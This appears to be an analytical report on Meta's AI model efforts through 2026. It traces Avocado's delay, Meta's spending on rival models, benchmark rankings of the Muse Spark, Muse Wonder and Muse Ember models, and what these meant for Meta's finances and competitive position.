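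The volume of use is also a poor measure of need. By April, Meta's employees were competing on internal leaderboards to use the most Anthropic tokens, and someone trying to win such a contest will ask a model to do unnecessary work. Meta later removed the leaderboards.

In two cases, though, quality clearly mattered. The Financial Times's sources said Meta had picked Gemini for tasks such as removing harmful content because it was better than Llama. This is direct evidence that Llama was behind, which nobody seriously disputed by 2026. It can't be evidence about Avocado, which wasn't finished when Meta made the choice.

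Meta also relied on a rival's model for coding. Its engineers began using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, heavily at the start of 2026, and at one point Meta projected that it could spend as much as $10 billion a year on Anthropic's models. Later in the year it was still spending hundreds of millions of dollars a month. Even $200 million a month is $2.4 billion a year, well above the Google Cloud contract's average of about $1.7 billion. Meta's best-documented dependence on a rival's model was therefore on Claude, although the headlines in March and June were about Gemini.

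Low price can't explain spending on that scale. Bloomberg's sources said Meta buys models through several platforms depending on availability and cost, which explains its choice of seller but not its decision to use outside models. Capacity may explain part of that decision. The simplest explanation for the rest is that engineers found Claude better at programming than anything Meta had.

Meta's behaviour after April is more informative than its earlier purchases, because from then on it could choose Muse Spark. By June it was increasingly using Muse Spark instead of outside models, according to Bloomberg's summary of the Financial Times story, which mentioned the change in connection with safety work. Meta was still paying Anthropic large sums after that. This fits the public tests, in which Muse Spark was close to the leading models overall but clearly behind in coding.

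The fit is suggestive, but quality was not the only factor in either change. Google's cap gave Meta a reason to switch from Gemini even if Muse Spark was slightly worse. Sorting harmful posts also calls for a cheap model that is good enough, whereas an engineer with a difficult bug wants the best one available. Coding also depends on the tool built around the model, and Meta launched its own, Muse Code, only in August. For four months after Muse Spark's release, Meta's engineers had the model but no finished product to match Claude Code.

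Falling purchases from Anthropic would be just as ambiguous, because Meta had reasons to buy less even if its own models had not caught up. Meta cut some of that spending over the summer, and its employees increasingly used Muse Code. But token costs had risen, and Friedman had told some employees that avoiding Anthropic's tools could reduce its revenue before its planned stock market listing. Meta also had a legal or contractual concern about accidentally training its own tools on rivals' outputs. In June it strictly limited the use of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in its applied AI division for that reason, according to The Next Web's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (2026). In one memo, Meta told some teams to pause tasks that used them.

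### The engineers Meta reassigned

Just after the release of Muse Spark, The Information reported that Meta was also reassigning its own engineers to bring its models to the top level sooner and "compete in the AI race". On 9 April, the day after the release, Reuters described what appear to be the same transfers. The Star's *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team* (2026) reported that Meta was drafting top software engineers from across the company into Saba's Applied AI Engineering unit and had begun telling them that week.

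*Meta Builds New AI 'Data Engine' Teams to Train Smarter Models* (Jungco, 2026) described the unit on 6 March, six days before Tan's story in the Times, so the unit was not a hasty reaction to that report. Executives would have seen at least some of Avocado's test results by then and may have set up the unit partly in response. But every large developer needs the data pipelines and evaluation systems the unit was meant to build, even if its latest model did well.

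Reuters also tied the transfers to a reorganisation ahead of layoffs. Meta eventually moved 7,000 workers into AI-related jobs while planning to cut about 8,000 roles, so the number of people who changed jobs is a poor measure of how worried it was about its models. Its stated aim of reaching the state of the art more quickly is better evidence, because it suggests Meta didn't think it was there yet. Meta had also told reporters this at the launch.

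Coding was still a priority that summer. In July Saba asked engineers across the company to write at least one code change a week to help improve Meta's models. Mann reported in August, in *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI*, that Meta was asking thousands of engineers to use MetaCode, its in-house coding agent, in their daily work for the same purpose. Saba's small request suggests that most engineers did not already prefer MetaCode to Claude Code, though it is also a sensible way to collect training data from busy engineers.

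## What the delay meant for Meta's position

Meta could afford to buy Claude for its engineers, but it was harder to explain to investors why its own models were worth the money. In January it had planned capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026. PYMNTS wrote in March that Avocado was supposed to be the "near-term proof" that AI would drive the company's growth. Gizmodo's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Hiring Spree Doesn’t Seem to Be Going So Great* (2026) also listed Meta's promise to spend $600 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States by 2028 and one researcher's pay package, Andrew Tulloch's, which some reports valued at up to $1.5 billion over at least six years.

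Amazon, Microsoft and Google were spending on a similar scale, but they could rent out computing power they didn't need. Meta had no cloud business, as PYMNTS pointed out, so it depended on AI to improve its own products. The delay was still less dangerous than this difference suggests, because Meta already used AI to choose advertisements and recommend posts, and that work didn't depend on Avocado beating Gemini. The data centres would also serve later models, so a two-month delay to one model did little to reduce their value.

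The delay further damaged Meta's credibility. Llama 4 had disappointed people and Meta had never released Behemoth, so a poor Avocado would have been the company's third failure in a row and the first by its expensive new team.

By October, seven months after the delay, Meta had raised its planned 2026 spending to $145 billion, which was above its January range and 101 percent more than it spent in 2025, according to *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026). *Meta to release new AI model with advanced coding capabilities ‘soon’* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a July Bloomberg report that Meta was also considering a cloud service and that executives were debating whether to sell raw computing capacity or access to AI models. Selling raw capacity would bring in revenue even if Meta's models were mediocre.

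### The retreat from open weights

Avocado's ranking mattered more because Meta had decided to keep the model closed. A company that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own machines, retrain it and keep confidential data in-house. Many customers will accept a somewhat weaker model for these advantages. Meta also benefited when outsiders improved Llama for free. *Meta’s Complicated AI Context* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces a passage about Luke Sernau, a Google engineer who wrote that Meta had in effect gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor".

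A closed model has none of these attractions. Switching from one company's closed model to another's is often easy, so Meta has to offer better answers or a lower price. An open-weight model ranked just below Gemini 3 could have been very popular in March 2026, but a closed model at that rank would have needed to be cheap.

Meta's own apps are a partial exception. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp have billions of users, and most of them will never compare the built-in assistant with Gemini. The model has to be good enough for them and cheap for Meta to run. But most of these users pay nothing, so they can't directly repay the cost of building the model.

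Meta's retreat from open models was only partial. When it released Muse Spark in April, it withheld the model's architecture and code but said it hoped to open-source future versions, according to Quartz. In August it released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. Siegler attributed this change to the success of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and to growing hostility towards OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought Meta partly wanted good publicity. By November Artificial Analysis was also testing a model called Muse Spark Open. Meta kept its most capable models closed, so it still had to compete on quality or price with those.

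### The share price on 13 March

Meta's shares fell 3.83 percent on Friday 13 March, the day after the Times published its story. Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency, linked the fall to the reported delay. It reported that all seven of the big American technology companies closed lower that day and that Meta fell furthest.

The broader market also fell that day. The war in Iran had pushed oil back above $100 a barrel, the S&P 500 lost 0.6 percent, and the Nasdaq composite lost 0.9 percent, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/13/2026* (2026). Meta fell about 2.9 percentage points more than the Nasdaq, a gap that the market-wide decline does not explain.

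The Avocado story is the most likely cause of most of that fall, but a single day's fall can't show what worried investors. They may have minded that the model was weak, that it was late, or that Meta was about to waste a great deal of money, and some may have sold for unrelated reasons. The fall also isn't evidence about Avocado's quality, because investors were reacting to the same newspaper story as everyone else.

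The fall on 13 March wasn't especially large. On 26 March Meta's shares dropped about 8 percent, mainly because of jury verdicts, on a day when the Nasdaq lost 2.4 percent. After subtracting the Nasdaq's fall on each day, that drop was roughly twice as large as the one on 13 March. Even then, Barchart (2026) described analysts as broadly positive about Meta, with 46 "buy" ratings.

Meta was also preparing to lay off thousands of people that spring, but neither PYMNTS nor Gizmodo mentioned job cuts in its account of the delay. Reuters did link the layoffs to the transfers of engineers into AI jobs in April, but that link concerned staffing, not Avocado's test results. Meta was spending well over $100 billion on infrastructure, which gave it a reason to save on salaries regardless of how well Avocado performed.

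### Two views of Meta's prospects

The pessimistic view was that Meta had spent a fortune without gaining a place among the leading labs. Gizmodo took roughly this view in its headline, and Gruber wrote on Daring Fireball that he suspected Meta might be a year or more away from a competitive model. A stronger claim, which neither made, is that only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were still in the race and no amount of money would get Meta back into it. This claim is worth testing because it follows fairly naturally from their views and later rankings can show it to be wrong.

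Meta took the optimistic view that its first model mattered less than its rate of improvement. Its spokesman, speaking to Gizmodo, repeated Zuckerberg's January line about a "rapid trajectory". Both men had an obvious interest in saying so, and a company can say this about any weak model, since nobody can check a trajectory until the later models exist. The argument was still reasonable, because TBD Lab had spent much of its first year hiring people and writing new training code, and it would not have to repeat all of that for its second model.

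Both views can be right, because a company can improve very quickly and still never catch up if its rivals improve just as quickly. To vindicate the optimists, Meta's later models had to close the gap with the best rival models available at the time, not just beat Muse Spark.

### Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1

Muse Spark was mostly well received in April. Meta told Axios that the model significantly narrowed the gap with its rivals, and Artificial Analysis broadly agreed, ranking it fourth on its Intelligence Index, five points behind the leaders. This showed that Gruber had been too gloomy. Kahn called the model a "bellwether" for Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar push into AI, but one model wasn't enough to judge how fast Meta was improving.

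Three months later, on 9 July, Meta released its next model, Muse Spark 1.1, which it said was better than Google's latest Gemini at coding and reasoning. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, noted that Meta had used only older models in its comparisons with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both companies' newest models ranked above Muse Spark 1.1 on one public coding leaderboard.

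Artificial Analysis had revised its index since April, and the first Muse Spark scored 43 on the new version, compared with 52 on the old one. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51 on the new version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). Gaining eight points in three months is fast, but Muse Spark 1.1 trailed Claude Fable 5 (60), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (59) and Claude Opus 4.8 (56).

GPT-5.4, which had shared first place in April, scored 51 on the revised index. On that scale, Muse Spark was eight points behind GPT-5.4 at release, and Muse Spark 1.1 was nine points behind Fable 5 at release. In three months Meta had caught up with GPT-5.4 but was still about as far behind the best model. This is decent evidence that Meta could keep pace with the leaders, which few people would have expected in March, but not that it was gaining on them.

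Muse Spark 1.1 improved most in coding, where Muse Spark had been weakest. The score on Artificial Analysis's Coding Index rose from 59 to 71, and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the new version ranked third among the models the firm had tested. It was still weak at office work. On the revised version of GDPval-AA, it was rated 1376 and Fable 5 was rated 1760, which means that Fable 5 would win about nine comparisons in ten.

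Part of the overall gain came from training the model to decline questions instead of guessing. Its score on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 4 to 18 because it declined much more often, even though it answered slightly fewer questions correctly. This is useful to anyone relying on the answers, but it isn't an increase in knowledge.

Zuckerberg promised "aggressive pricing", and Meta's prices were low. Artificial Analysis estimated that Muse Spark 1.1 cost about $0.26 per task in the index, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna got the same score as Muse Spark 1.1 for $0.21 per task.

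The idea of a three-company race looked wrong by mid-July. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) listed six labs with a model above 50 points, compared with two in early June:

| Lab | Best model, 17 July 2026 | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 57 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.5 | 54 |
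| Z AI | GLM-5.2 | 51 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 |

Google, whose models Avocado had compared poorly with in March, wasn't on the list. The cut-off of 50 is arbitrary, and a model with 51 points is not the equal of one with 60. But new competitors could evidently come close to the leaders, and Moonshot AI and Z AI probably didn't need anything like Meta's budget to do it. That counts against the claim that Meta was shut out, but it isn't very flattering to Meta, which had spent so much to finish level with Z AI.

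### Watermelon and Muse Wonder

Watermelon was the code name for the model after Avocado. The Times mentioned in its March story that Meta was developing it, and people who thought the first Muse model was only a beginning expected Watermelon to be the real test.

At the beginning of July, Business Insider reported that a new Meta model was competitive with GPT-5.5 on several well-known benchmarks and used an "order of magnitude" more computing capacity than Muse Spark. Deutscher took this to be the Muse Spark update that Wang had just promised, which came out six days later as version 1.1. But the description fits Watermelon better, since Muse Spark 1.1 was an inexpensive model and Siegler was still calling Watermelon "forthcoming" at the end of August.

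Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says that both use "larger, stronger base models" than the Muse Spark line and that Meta trained them at Prometheus, its gigawatt-scale data centre. Judging by size and timing, Watermelon very probably became Muse Wonder, but it is unclear whether the code name covered one model or both.

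Meta's scores were much closer to the top than in July. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reported that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Intelligence Index, the same as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and three points more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. A second testing firm, Vals, ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks.

Forlini reported in Fortune that Meta had reached the frontier, a claim Zuckerberg had made in an interview with the Financial Times. Fortune repeated it in its own headline, and it was fair on the scores available that day, which put Meta's model two points behind the best in the world. Bill Nguyen, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, told the magazine that Meta had "caught up way faster than I thought".

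Two weeks later, on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index, with harder tests of coding and scientific work. Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was sixth with 50 points. Artificial Analysis also tested Muse Wonder Full, which had the best score on one of the nine component tests, GDP.pdf, but was not in the top six. Its total must therefore have been 50 or less, at least eight points behind Opus 5.5. Earlier in the month it had beaten GPT-6 Astra by three points, and now it was at least seven points behind.

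Muse Wonder Full hadn't got worse in two weeks. One explanation is that the new tests measure things Meta had worked on less. Version 5 gives a quarter of its weight to science, including 70 research tasks that a model carries out on a computer, and it drops SciCode, on which Muse Spark 1.1 had done well. A less charitable explanation is that Meta had tuned its models to well-known public tests. In the new version, 60 percent of the index comes from tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't easily prepare for.

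Meta had anticipated the second explanation. In its announcement, it discusses "benchmaxxing", or training a model to do well on popular tests, and describes an experiment on how well its models handle unfamiliar tasks. It tested Muse Wonder Full and an earlier model, Muse Spark 1.3, on tasks like those it had focused on in post-training and on tasks it had not targeted. Based on the older model's results, Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than its score on the familiar ones would have predicted. Meta says this is because a stronger base model gets more general benefit from post-training.

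That result is plausible and interesting, but it compares Meta's new model only with its old one, and rival models may generalise better still. The drop on version 5 can't settle the question, because the new tests are both more private and more scientific than the old ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro also fell, from about three points behind the leader to 12 points behind, so whatever the cause, it didn't affect Meta alone.

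The results for each of Meta's main models are below. Only the gaps within a row are meaningful, because the index changed between releases.

| Date | Meta's model | Score | Rival model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | 52 | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro (joint first) | 57 |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5 (first) | 60 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 (first) | 58 |
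| Late October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | 50 or less | Claude Opus 5.5 (first) | 58 |
| November 2026 | Muse Wonder | 44 | GPT-6.2 Astra (second) | 62 |

The results through mid-October suggest that Meta had caught up, but the November results alone suggest that it never had. The last row is a little unfair to Meta because it uses the weaker of the two Wonder models. Even so, the evidence that Meta was closing the gap is mostly one good result, and most of that gain disappeared when the tests changed. There is much stronger evidence that Meta was improving quickly.

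Muse Wonder cost $6.95 per task in version 5 of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 11 points higher and cost $1.27 per task. A customer choosing by these figures alone would have had no reason to pick Muse Wonder, Meta's best publicly priced model.

Muse Ember, the small model that Meta released in November, was much better value. It matched Claude Haiku 5.5's score of 36 at about a third of the cost, with each task costing only $0.14. On the knowledge test, it gave fewer correct answers than similar models, but it seldom gave false ones because it declined to answer 64 percent of the questions. Because so many people use Meta's apps for free, a model like this may matter more to the company's business than Muse Wonder does.

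### Whether Meta has a product people want

Good models are worth little to Meta if people don't use them. In August, Siegler thought Meta had got back near the frontier impressively fast, but he remained sceptical about what it would do there. He argued that Meta had acquired some successful products but had lately had trouble building its own. It had tried to buy Manus, which makes AI agents, but China had blocked the deal. Siegler was waiting to see whether Hatch, the consumer agent Meta was then testing, would be the product that mattered.

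In September, Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse, which is probably the finished version of Hatch. It reached the top of Apple's App Store, and OpenAI soon announced a competing product called Dots. Forlini cited a Reuters report that Wall Street now expected Muse to bring in revenue. Zuckerberg has said more than 10 million people have used it, according to a Fortune headline. Nguyen thought Meta might "win" the consumer market.

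This is a better answer to Siegler than anything Meta had in August, but it's early. A top App Store ranking reflects a burst of downloads, and people often try an app once and forget it. Ten million is also a small fraction of the billions who use Meta's other apps.

Muse has a free version and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Even if all 10 million people had taken the $20 subscription, Meta would earn $2.4 billion a year, less than 2 percent of its planned capital spending for 2026. Muse could grow a lot and help Meta sell advertising, but its subscriptions don't yet come close to justifying the investment that worried people in March.

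### Where Meta ranked at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, Meta's rank depends heavily on who is judging. In the newest ranking based on users' votes, its Muse Wonder model is fourth with a rating of 1511, behind three versions of Google's Gemini 4 (1527, 1520 and 1513) and just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (1506). Arena, the company behind LMArena, collected the votes up to 22 November, and IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, reported the results.

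These differences are so small that, by the usual formula, voters would prefer the top Gemini model to Muse Wonder only about 52 times in 100. Muse Wonder's margin of error overlaps with those of most other models in the top ten, including Claude Opus 4.6, which was already available when Meta delayed Avocado. Arena's own text leaderboard for 20 November had only Anthropic and Google models in its top ten, which contradicts Muse Wonder's fourth place unless the two lists used different settings. The safest conclusion is that people chatting with Muse Wonder like it about as much as the best models from Google and Anthropic.

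OpenAI has no model in the top ten of IT之家's list, although it is still widely seen as a contender. Its GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Claude Fable 5.2 on the Intelligence Index of 17 November (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 points. The leading companies on this index were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the same three that Tan's sources had named in March.

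Meta was fourth at best. Muse Wonder scored 44 points, slightly behind the 46 that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored in October, though Muse Wonder Full may have been a little ahead of both. According to Artificial Analysis, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models that no competitor could beat on score without costing more, and most of those models were OpenAI's.

Coding is still a weak spot for Meta on at least one measure. In April the first Muse Spark came seventh in Arena's ranking for websites and apps. In the November list that IT之家 published, Meta had no model in the top ten, which consisted of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba.
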